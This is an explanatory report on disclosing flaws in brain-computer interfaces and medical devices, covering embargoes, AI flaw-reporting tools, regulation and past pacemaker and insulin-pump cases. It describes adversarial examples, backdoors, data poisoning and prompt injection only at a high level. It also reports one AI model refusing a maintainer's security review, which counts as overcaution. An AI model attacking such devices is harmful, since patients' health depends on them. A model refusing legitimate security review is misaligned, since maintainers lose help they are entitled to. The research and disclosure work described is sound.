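Adversarial training is only a partial fix. CERT/CC warns that two other proposed defences, cleaning the input beforehand and hiding the information an attacker uses to compute the disturbance, fail against an attacker who knows about them. An advisory that explains such a defence may therefore help attackers defeat it, whereas a fix that adds a missing check to ordinary code still works after everyone has read about it.

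Robust training can also reduce accuracy. Every user of a speller would notice the extra errors daily, while the attack might never happen. A maker could reasonably decide against the change. A finder who had waited 90 days would then have to decide whether to publish while the decoder was still vulnerable.

Updating is easiest when the decoder runs on a computer outside the body, as it does in many experimental implanted interfaces. A stimulator that adapts its own pulses may run its algorithm inside the body, so an update might require a clinic visit, and if it went wrong, the last resort could be surgery. Even an external decoder needs testing with its users after an update, because they have adapted to how the old one responds.

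### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Spring and colleagues wanted the machine learning and security communities to learn each other's habits, since researchers who attack learned models usually publish without warning anyone, while security teams expect notice. They did not propose a new procedure, but they suggested a specialist response team for machine learning, like those for industrial control systems. They also preferred to set priorities based on what a flaw means for each party instead of computing one number. The triage entry for the MONAI flaw used this kind of scheme.

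Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes an AI Security Incident Response Team that works alongside CERT/CC. The two teams review reports, contact the affected companies and can issue CVE numbers for flaws in AI systems.

A 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors grew out of a 2024 workshop where participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better ways to share the reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar plan in more detail. A central body would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Researchers who followed agreed rules in good faith would get safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action.

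A tag such as "EEG decoder" would partly solve the problem of finding someone to report to. Makers could subscribe to the tag without telling the public which algorithm they use, and the finder would not have to guess whom to notify.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into a working reporting tool. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Researchers who asked the team where to report flaws affecting several AI companies were often told to fill in several different forms. FLARE-AI produces one standard report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to several developers, incident databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC.

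The tool accepts a broad range of problems. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) had proposed a wider definition, any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Under either definition, an EEG decoder that misreads crafted signals has a flaw that can be reported before anyone decides whether it deserves a CVE number.

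However, the team designed FLARE-AI for general-purpose AI. None of the 12 systems it surveyed or the 32 organisations it consulted belongs to a medical regulator or device maker. A finder could still use FLARE-AI to reach CERT/CC, which could contact makers and the FDA. A better reporting route would help with ownership and perhaps with numbering, but it would not make the decoder harder to fool.

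### Limiting what the model can do

CERT/CC also recommends surrounding a learned model with safeguards that do not depend on it. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) did this for automated insulin delivery in *GlucOS*. They assumed the learned model might be malicious and wrote separate software to limit the damage.

Every five minutes, two programs each calculate a dose. One is a neural network that tries to predict what glucose will do, for example after a meal, so that it can deliver insulin early. The other is a simple formula that considers only current measurements and the insulin already in the body. Venugopalan and colleagues observed that over a long enough period, all correct dosing methods should deliver the same total, because food largely determines how much insulin a person needs. The network should differ from the formula mainly in its timing. The software therefore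 lets the network run ahead by a fixed amount:

Σ (*d* − *s*) ≤ 3*b*

Here *d* is each dose attributed to the network, *s* is the dose the formula would have given, and *b* is the insulin the person needs per hour without eating. The sum covers the past three hours, so someone who needs one unit an hour could receive at most three units early. If the network's dose would exceed the limit, the software reduces it to fit. A similar limit applies to giving too little. Both limits apply whether an adversarial example, a backdoor or an ordinary error caused the bad dose, so nobody has to find the cause first.

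The team tested the limit on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator. With the network working properly, the patients spent 88.44% of the time in the healthy glucose range. The team then multiplied every dose by ten. Without the limit, time in range fell to zero, and the overdose would probably have been fatal. With the limit, the patients stayed in range 78.22% of the time, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends.

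The limit also restricts a network that is working well. The results without an attack, as average time in range, were:

| Virtual patients | Network alone | Network with limit | Formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 86.60% | 85.42% | 77.31% |
| Adolescents | 85.23% | 82.38% | 81.98% |
| Adults | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88.25% |

Adults and children kept most of the benefit of the neural network, but adolescents lost nearly all of it.

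There is less evidence from real use. Seven people took part, but six used only an alert that warns of low glucose in advance, and one used the whole system to deliver insulin. During a week when the network set the doses, that person's glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% before, and the software used the formula's dose instead of the network's 27.1% of the time. The team tested the protection against tampered pump commands on a pump attached to a stuffed animal, and did not attack the system while anyone depended on it.

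GlucOS also doesn't cover the attack that Elnawawy and colleagues studied, because Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the glucose sensor's readings haven't been tampered with. If an attacker falsifies them, the network and the formula both receive the same false data, and the limit is no longer based on the patient's real glucose level. Venugopalan and colleagues also assume that the phone's operating system is secure. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven published work on phones and diabetes care in 2008. In an interview with Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Preuveneers said the first assumption to drop now would be that the phone is a trusted device, because of everything else that runs on it.

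The approach should carry over to brain stimulators, where engineers can cap the strength and total amount of stimulation regardless of the model's output. It could also limit a wheelchair's speed. It would do little for a speller, because letters have no safe range and a false "yes" to a question about treatment looks exactly like a real one. A maker could at most have the device ask for confirmation before important messages, which would slow down people who already communicate slowly.

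For devices where a cap does work, an embargo could give the maker time to build and test it, even though the model itself has no complete fix.

### Whether an embargo still buys time

An embargo helps only if attackers don't learn of the flaw while the maker is fixing it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that attackers stay unaware for that long. Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026, someone privately reported a flaw that let outsiders reach files they should not see. It had been found using Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Madhavapeddy opened the proposed fix publicly so that others could review it, and within about ten minutes the logs of a live web server showed probes for the same type of flaw.

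Before that, Madhavapeddy had asked an AI agent to examine the code, giving it only a rough idea of the problem. One model refused on security grounds. Another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related flaws, and the agent built a working attack on a local server in under a minute.

The probes suggest that attackers watch public code and that users may have only minutes to install a fix. They came after the fix was public, so they do not show that a secret leaked. Some of the timing could be coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try this sort of attack on websites. The agent's success is more troubling for embargoes, because it needed only a vague description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, drew attention to the case and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that discovery this fast was incompatible with existing open-source embargoes.

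Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent running GPT-4, a model now far out of date, exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions and one (7%) when it did not. Madhavapeddy also cites security-industry figures for the average time from a patch to the first exploitation, which was about 63 days in 2018–19, fell below zero in 2024 and is now −7 days, so attacks begin on average a week before the patch. This average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws within a week. Many of the early attackers presumably found the flaw without help from a disclosure.

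By late 2026, finding a software flaw no longer required much skill. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience spent six hours using two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. An outside company confirmed it within a day, and the flaw received a CVE number. In October, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reported that details of a major flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked while researchers were still rushing to patch it, and that attempted attacks surged.

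In a May 2026 paper, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now "defender remediation throughput", meaning how quickly defenders can check reports, decide which matter and release fixes. AI has multiplied the reports, but the number of maintainers has hardly changed. On this view, the length of an embargo is a secondary problem, because a longer one achieves little if nobody is free to write the fix. Madhavapeddy, who quotes the paper, largely agrees and adds that writing a security patch that breaks nothing else is more work than finding the flaw.

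The two views are mostly compatible, but they lead to different advice. If secrecy fails quickly, finders should shorten embargoes and say less in public before a fix is ready. If repair is the slowest step, they could do more good by sending a tested fix with the report. For an adversarial weakness in EEG decoders, the general idea has been public for years, so finders can keep secret only the particular method and how well it works.

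All of this evidence comes from software that anyone can download or reach over the internet. An agent can try thousands of attacks in an afternoon on a copy of a web library, but not on an implant whose code is private. An attacker may also have to get within radio range of the patient. Ten minutes is therefore a poor estimate of how soon someone would attack an implanted stimulator. It is more realistic for parts of the system that resemble web software, such as cloud servers and open-source libraries, and perhaps for the phone app.

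Repair is also slower for implants. Google can send a browser update straight to its users, while an implant maker has to test a change for safety and may need to see each patient. Even if an attacker needs three months to turn a published method into a working attack on an implant, an update that takes a year would arrive nine months after the attack was ready.

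## Which rules already apply and which are missing

Researchers are publishing these attacks while regulation is only partly in place. Since March 2023, a company seeking to sell a new connected medical device in the United States has needed a plan for handling vulnerability reports. A company that sells an EEG headset for relaxation generally doesn't need such a plan there, but it will need one in the European Union from December 2027. The rules depend on how a product reaches its users, and they cover software flaws much better than weaknesses in machine learning models.

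### Approved medical devices

The main American law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a Bluetooth link or a USB port as a way to connect, so most wireless implants qualify. A company that applies to sell one must:

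- give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure;
- keep the device reasonably secure, with regular patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities;
- give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones.

A device that the FDA authorised before the law took effect is exempt from these duties until its maker submits a new application. Under a note in the U.S. Code, the FDA keeps its general authority over the safety of older devices. Medical devices often stay in use for ten years or more, so the older rules will matter for a long time.

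Section 524B suits flaws like those in MONAI, because the component list would show that a device uses the toolkit and the maker could install a corrected version. It is harder to apply to an adversarial weakness in an EEG decoder, because it does not mention learned models and its duty to patch only helps if a patch is possible. A maker could receive a report of such a weakness, judge the risk acceptable and change nothing. The law also sets no deadline for replying to the finder and does not make anyone responsible for warning other makers whose decoders have the same weakness.

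The FDA explains what it expects in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), this version added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with a new quality management rule. The recommendations are non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow them, because the FDA decides whether their devices may be sold.

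A separate FDA guidance document, still a draft, deals directly with learned models. It was published in January 2025, and the threats it covers include data poisoning, which can plant a backdoor, and model evasion, another name for adversarial examples, according to the National Law Review. HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes the recommended defences, which include adversarial training and checks on the model's inputs. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency hoped to finalise the document within 12 months. Even the final version would create no new legal duties, because the FDA explains that the word "should" in its guidance marks a recommendation.

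The FDA generally lets companies install routine security patches without a new application, but retraining a decoder can require fresh review because it might also change how the device performs for ordinary users. A predetermined change control plan could shorten the delay. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves them in advance. If the plan included retraining against newly published attacks, the maker could act on a private report much sooner, and the finder could agree to a shorter embargo.

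The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art in information security, protect it against unauthorised access, and report serious incidents to the authorities. It does not explicitly require a process for receiving vulnerability reports. According to *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, medical BCIs fall into the highest risk class in both the US and the EU, although the EU puts devices that only monitor the body in a lower class.

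The EU's AI Act is more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. A medical device with a learned model generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The 2024 text applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the date to as late as August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of these requirements do not apply directly. Device makers may therefore never have to comply with Article 15 itself, though the Commission could write similar requirements into device law.

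*Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, calls for broader changes, including a precautionary approach to BCIs in the revised device rules and separate treatment of therapy and enhancement. Its main legal recommendations concern the integrity of the person more than security, and none would give regulators a test for whether a decoder resists attack.

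### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy, and left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could take months or years, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington. The firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

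The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device that advises on adjusting a patient's insulin would rank as high risk even if it only gives information. The maker would then have to test the finished product on up to ten elements, described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). For the element that covers deliberate attacks, testers would try to push the device outside its intended task through manipulative prompts or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail.

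This would be a real security test, but it would miss most of the attacks on EEG decoders and glucose predictors, because the FDA is concerned here with models that generate content such as text, images or audio. A decoder that chooses between four commands does not generate such content, though a speech implant that produces a synthetic voice might. Perhaps few products qualify so far. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing a conversational product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A fixed protocol runs behind that product's conversation and should limit what a hijacked model could do, much as the dose limit does in GlucOS.

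The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might include repeating the original tests and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. Both could reveal a gradual decline in performance, but an attack on one patient would probably not appear in the sample. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also notes that the monitoring may require new legal powers.

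Many of these devices will run on a model that another company built. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the developer can update the model, and the device maker must somehow detect the change and check that the device is still safe. Disclosure also becomes harder, because a finder who reports a prompt injection to the device maker has told the company responsible to the FDA, but perhaps not the company able to retrain the model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including their safeguards and their commitments to announce updates, but acknowledges that they have little incentive to do so.

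The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging devices by independence and harm, but asked for objective criteria and objected to introducing a new classification system indirectly. It also opposed treating products for patients as riskier by default, a possibility the FDA had raised because patients may be less able to judge an output. For deliberate attacks, the FDA's worry seems well founded, since a patient alone at home has nobody else to question a strange result. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their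 own tools.

### Devices in clinical trials

Most implanted BCIs in the United States are still in trials, which usually run under an investigational device exemption. Section 524B does not apply to devices in these trials. The FDA lists five kinds of application that trigger the section's requirements, and all five are for permission to market a device.

Blue Goat Cyber's *IDE Cybersecurity*, a security vendor's guide, notes that the sponsor of a clinical trial must still follow binding federal regulations, and warns that poor security evidence can delay enrolment. The sponsor has to analyse the risks to participants and report unexpected serious harm from the device within ten working days, but does not have to file that report for a vulnerability that has not yet hurt anyone. The FDA's 2026 guidance also covers trials, though the agency asks for less documentation than it does for a product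 on sale because it weighs the risks and benefits of a trial differently. The agency recommends that consent forms mention cybersecurity risks, so if a team finds a serious attack during a trial, participants may need to hear about it before they decide whether to continue.

In the EU, a device in a trial must meet the general safety requirements, including those on information security, except for the aspects under study. Neither system explicitly requires a sponsor to accept vulnerability reports from strangers. Notification could still be easier than for a product on sale. A trial has a named sponsor and an ethics committee, and the investigators know every participant, so a finder can reach everyone at risk through them.

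### Headsets sold for wellness

Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not enforce medical device requirements for low-risk products that make only general claims, such as help with relaxation or focus. Most consumer EEG headsets are sold on such claims, which keeps them outside section 524B. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose poor security is unfair or deceptive, and California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. Neither rule sets a standard for learned models or explicitly requires headset companies to accept vulnerability reports.

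*When Thoughts Go Digital* (Mathews and Kim, 2026) describes state laws on neural data in Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana. All four require companies to secure the data, and Colorado and Connecticut also require consent before a company collects it. These privacy laws protect the information that leaves the headset. They would be relevant to a *BrainPhone* attack, in which an app extracts speech from EEG. They have little bearing on the radio attack in *Brain-Hack*, which made a speller type "I HATE MIT" when the user meant "I LOVE MIT" but stole no data.

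European rules for consumer products are stricter, and they will soon be clearer about disclosure than the rules for implants. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products but excludes medical devices. Since September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The Act does not mention adversarial examples. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is probably broad enough to include them, but it may be unclear to a headset maker what counts as fixing one.

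The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even if the maker claims no medical purpose. The EU's AI Act treats systems that infer emotions from biometric data as high-risk, which may bring some headsets under Article 15.

International bodies have so far only made recommendations. UNESCO's member states adopted one on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It mainly covers issues such as mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it is not binding on companies. Mathews and Kim report that the OECD has advised policymakers to encourage "safety by design" and to include cybersecurity in safety assessments. China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024.

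### Research models with no product

In much of the published work, researchers attack a model that they trained themselves on public recordings, as in the speller experiments from Wuhan. No patient depends on such a model and no company sells it, so device law does not apply. The AI Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. An ethics committee may review how a team records people's brain activity, but it usually has little reason to ask what an attacker could learn from the paper.

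The team therefore has nobody it must notify, even if the method would also work on a product. These papers are published before regulation, which may never come, because requiring security updates for a model that exists only in a laboratory would be strange. Any limits have to come from the researchers and the conferences and journals that publish their work.

### What regulators could require of brain interfaces

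In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Tyler Schroder and colleagues at Yale argue that regulators have tight rules for an implant's hardware and loose ones for its software. They want regulators to act before BCIs become generally available, while the designs are still easy to change. Their proposals would require:

- at least one way to update the software without surgery;
- a check by the device that nobody has tampered with an update before it installs;
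- authentication for anyone who views data or changes settings, with separate permissions for each;
- a way for patients to reset logins, and controls over when the device connects to a network;
- encryption of data travelling to or from the implant;
- proof that the maker has trained its models against adversarial attacks.

Being able to update implants without surgery would help disclosure the most. Implanted BCIs are meant to run for 12 to 15 years with no physical access, and an embargo achieves little if the fix has to wait for an operation. Section 524B requires makers to provide patches but does not specify how patches should reach an implant. Wireless updates also give attackers a new way in, which is why the tamper check is needed. Schroder and colleagues also want makers to build in automatic recovery from failed updates.

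Encryption is a similar compromise. Makers have often left it out because implants have very little power to spare, and a 2020 survey cited in the paper found no encryption in seven existing designs. Schroder and colleagues would therefore make it optional for data stored on an implant with no physical port. Some of the other proposals could conflict with emergency care. If a patient has switched off the connection or is the only person with the login, a doctor treating a seizure may be unable to adjust the stimulator. A regulator would need to add a form of emergency access that an attacker could not easily use.

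The proposal on learned models is the least developed. A maker could prove it had done adversarial training without showing that the training worked. Schroder and colleagues also do not say which attacks the training should cover or how strong those attacks should be. It would be more informative to require test results, such as how often a decoder fails when an attacker can change the signal by a stated amount. Schroder and colleagues do not propose how makers should receive reports from outside researchers.

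### Legal protection and risk for researchers

American researchers worry most about two federal laws. One is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted software, such as the encryption on an insulin pump's code. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. In 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on certain products, including implanted medical devices. The Librarian has since broadened that exemption, and renewed it in October 2024. To qualify, researchers must have obtained the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, and must work in a way that avoids harm to people.

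In the same round, the Copyright Office declined to support a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It concluded that the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. Someone who tests a medical chatbot through the maker's website may therefore have less protection than someone who takes apart a pump they own.

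The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to computers without authorisation. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy probably protects a researcher who fools a decoder to expose a weakness, although the department wrote it with ordinary security flaws in mind. It does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and a later administration could withdraw it. The legal risk is small for a team that attacks its own headset in its own laboratory, but much greater in a hospital, where a test like the one by Mirsky and colleagues would be very hard to defend without permission.

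European researchers face different rules in each country. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to information systems without permission, and contains no general exception for research. A 2022 directive (NIS2) requires each state to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure and to let people report vulnerabilities anonymously, but only encourages states not to prosecute them. Belgium has gone further, and since 2023 has given legal protection to those who meet certain conditions. One condition is that they publish nothing without the agreement of the national cybersecurity centre, so they lose the final say over publication, which is their main leverage over a slow manufacturer.

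China limits publication most directly. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, makers of network products must report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. People who find a vulnerability generally may not publish it before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. An academic attack on public EEG recordings probably falls outside these rules, because it does not concern a particular product. An attack on a commercial implant could easily fall within them, and a Chinese team would then not be allowed to warn foreign makers of similar devices before publication.

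### Where the gap lies

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Product | General security duty | Specific duty to resist attacks on learned models | Duty to accept vulnerability reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved medical device | US and EU | US: draft recommendation only. EU: 2027 at the earliest | US: new connected devices. EU: not explicit |
| Device in a trial | US: through trial rules. EU: yes | None in force | Not explicit |
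| Wellness headset | US: general consumer law. EU: product safety law | None in most cases | US: none. EU: from December 2027 |
| Research model | None | None | None |

Makers of approved medical devices already have to secure their software, but neither the US nor the EU yet has a rule in force that specifically requires them to show how well a device's learned model withstands deliberate attack. In the US, makers of wellness headsets and trial implants have no explicit duty to accept vulnerability reports. No US or EU rule makes anyone responsible for a weakness that many makers share, so whoever finds one has to decide alone whom to warn and how long to wait.

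## Precedents from computer security

For more than twenty years, researchers have had to decide whether and how to disclose flaws they found in pacemakers, insulin pumps, locks and cars. None of these flaws was in a learned model, and most had a known remedy, such as making the device check who is sending it commands. The cases therefore mostly show how companies respond when they know how a flaw could be fixed.

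### A defibrillator study that left out its method

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio with a unit called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues studied one model that Medtronic had introduced in the United States in 2003. The device did not encrypt its messages and accepted commands from unauthorised equipment. With a PC, an antenna and general-purpose radio hardware, the team could read a patient's name and diagnosis, change or disable therapies, and make the implant deliver a shock. They could also keep its radio active, which might drain the battery.

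The researchers worked in a laboratory with simulated patient data and kept their equipment within several centimetres of the implant. They did not try to extend the range, and they knew of no patient harmed by such an attack.

"Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators: Software Radio Attacks and Zero-Power Defenses" (2008) deliberately omits details that would let readers use it as a guide to an attack. It also departs from the field's usual practice by describing no scenarios in which an attacker hurts someone. It proposes a remedy, or at least a direction for one, for every weakness, and presents three prototype defences that run on energy harvested from radio waves so that they don't drain the implant's battery. One sounds an alarm when someone tries to communicate with the implant, another authenticates the device used to program it, and the third sends a cryptographic key as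 a sound that the patient can feel.

The paper's disclosure statement covers what the team withheld, but not whom it warned. Medtronic had commented in the press by the day before the findings came out. Schneier (2008) collected the reactions in *Hacking Medical Devices*. Medtronic welcomed the chance to discuss security, said it knew of no such incident in more than 30 years, and added that its newer implants with longer radio range had better protection. A competitor, St. Jude Medical, said it protected its implants with "proprietary techniques". Schneier thought the research was great and objected only to the companies' reasoning, since an attack nobody has noticed is still a risk.

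Later reports cast doubt on both companies' assurances. In March 2019 a US government advisory reported that the longer-range radio system in many Medtronic defibrillators had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands. Medtronic began releasing updates in 2020, 12 years after the original study. Critics challenged St. Jude's security techniques in 2016.

The study probably had more influence on the FDA than on Medtronic. William Maisel, the cardiologist on the team, became a senior scientist in the FDA's device centre in 2010. Kevin Fu, also on the team, became the centre's first acting director of medical device cybersecurity in 2021.

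### Insulin pumps and an eight-year wait

In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with type 1 diabetes, told a conference in Las Vegas how an outsider could send commands to his insulin pump. He at first withheld the maker's name and the details needed to repeat the attack. About three weeks later he identified the maker as Medtronic and complained that the company was playing down the problem. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, a 2012 study of how the FDA monitors products on sale, cited the demonstration as a sign of what might come.

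That October Barnaby Jack, who worked for the security company McAfee, demonstrated a more serious attack. Without the serial number Radcliffe had needed, he could make a Medtronic pump up to about 90 metres away empty its whole reservoir, which could be fatal. McAfee's commercial interest in the publicity doesn't make the demonstration less convincing. Medtronic brought in outside security experts. Two members of Congress had already asked for an official review, which in 2012 recommended that the FDA pay more attention to deliberate attacks.

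The vulnerable pumps stayed in use. A few years later two other researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, found that they could imitate the remote control of Medtronic's older models. They spent months trying to agree with the company and regulators on a fix. In August 2018 they presented the problem publicly, and Medtronic advised patients to switch off the remote-control feature. The researchers then wrote a phone app that could control the pumps and showed it privately to FDA officials in June 2019. Medtronic announced a recall about a week later, nearly eight years after Radcliffe's talk.

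According to *Cyber Risks Prediction and Analysis in Medical Emergency Equipment for Situational Awareness*, a flaw in old Medtronic pumps would have let an attacker give repeated doses or block a dose that the patient had requested. Medtronic could not adequately secure the pumps with new software, so it offered replacements to the roughly 4,000 US patients it had identified. The FDA knew of no confirmed case of harm.

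However, some patients were benefiting from the flaw. Because the pumps accepted commands from unauthorised equipment, people with diabetes had connected them to homemade closed-loop systems before any company sold one. Some sought out old pumps for this reason, and for them a more secure replacement meant losing a treatment that worked. When a maker fixes a similar flaw in a brain interface, patients or their carers may have been relying on it too.

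Radcliffe's next insulin-pump case went much more smoothly. In April 2016, while working for the security company Rapid7, Radcliffe privately reported radio weaknesses in a pump made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. That October, on the day Rapid7 published the weaknesses, the subsidiary sent about 114,000 patients a letter explaining how to switch off the radio or limit the size of a dose. These steps reduced the risk but did not repair the pump.

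### A short seller publishes first

The security company MedSec found weaknesses in St. Jude's heart implants and in the bedside unit that collects data from them. It took the findings to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, instead of to St. Jude. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. MedSec received a fee and a portion of any profit.

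Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016, while Abbott's $25 billion takeover of St. Jude was pending. The report claimed that attackers could make implants malfunction or drain their batteries, and it predicted a recall that would badly damage St. Jude's revenue. It left out the technical details needed to carry out the attacks. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day.

MedSec argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have suppressed a private report. St. Jude called the claims false and misleading, and sued both firms in September. A University of Michigan team that included Fu also questioned part of the evidence. It reproduced error messages that the report had presented as signs of a crash, and showed that they could appear on a properly working implant that was not connected to a heart. The team added that this did not prove the report wrong. In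 October, security consultants whom Muddy Waters had hired for the lawsuit said they had confirmed the main attacks.

On 9 January 2017, four and a half months after the report, the FDA confirmed that an intruder could exploit flaws in the bedside unit to send commands to an implant, and announced an update that would install itself over the network. It knew of no attack that had harmed a patient. In April it sent a warning letter to Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude. According to the letter, an assessment that St. Jude commissioned in 2014, about two years before its denial, had already identified one of the weaknesses, a universal code that unlocked the implants.

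The implants themselves took longer to fix. Pacemakers got an update in August 2017, a year after the report, and defibrillators got one in April 2018. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* notes that the defibrillator update also added a vibrating alert for a separate battery fault, and that doctors could switch off the radio in models too old to update.

Patients had to visit a clinic for the pacemaker update. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports that about 465,000 people were at risk, and that in one study 25% of patients had the update installed at their next visit. None of those patients had a pacing failure. Based on earlier updates, about three devices in 100,000 might stop working completely, or about 14 if all 465,000 patients had the update. Doctors had to weigh that small risk against an attack that nobody was known to have carried out,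 so it was reasonable for some of them to wait.

The case is hard to judge because the short seller, Muddy Waters, was largely right. It expected to profit, so it paid for research that St. Jude had every reason to avoid publicising. But a short seller earns nothing from a flaw that the maker quietly repairs, and earns more if investors are frightened. Muddy Waters therefore had a reason to publish before any fix existed and to present ambiguous evidence as certain. For more than four months after patients learned of the danger, they could do little about it except unplug the bedside unit, which would also have stopped their doctors from monitoring them.

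A team that attacks EEG decoders could do the same with a publicly traded BCI company. Outsiders would find the team's claims harder to check, because a decoder's failure rate depends heavily on the wearer and on what the attacker knows.

### Implants with no public fix

The closest precedent for brain interfaces is a study of a neurostimulator, an implant that treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain. In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Eduard Marin and colleagues, mostly at KU Leuven, fully worked out the radio protocol of a widely used model with inexpensive equipment and no inside information. The messages had no encryption or authentication, so the team could read them and send its own commands.

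Marin and colleagues withheld different details than the defibrillator team did. They described the message format but identified the company only as one of the leading manufacturers. Leaving out the name spares patients with that implant some worry and makes the attack a little harder to use, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company ever issued a fix. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the findings.

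The team proposed a fix that would work only for brain implants. The neurostimulator would turn the patient's brain signal, which is hard to predict, into a temporary secret key. It would send the key through the patient's body to the programming device, which would have to touch the patient's skin. In an emergency, a doctor could therefore get access without a password. Existing implants might not have the hardware to do this.

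Researchers were still reporting similar flaws in 2026. Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher who has a pacemaker, analysed a Biotronik pacemaker and the device used to program it with Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) summarises their talk. The pacemaker did not check who was changing its settings or replacing its software, and the team demonstrated some attacks at close range. Laskov does not mention any notice to Biotronik, any fix or any misuse.

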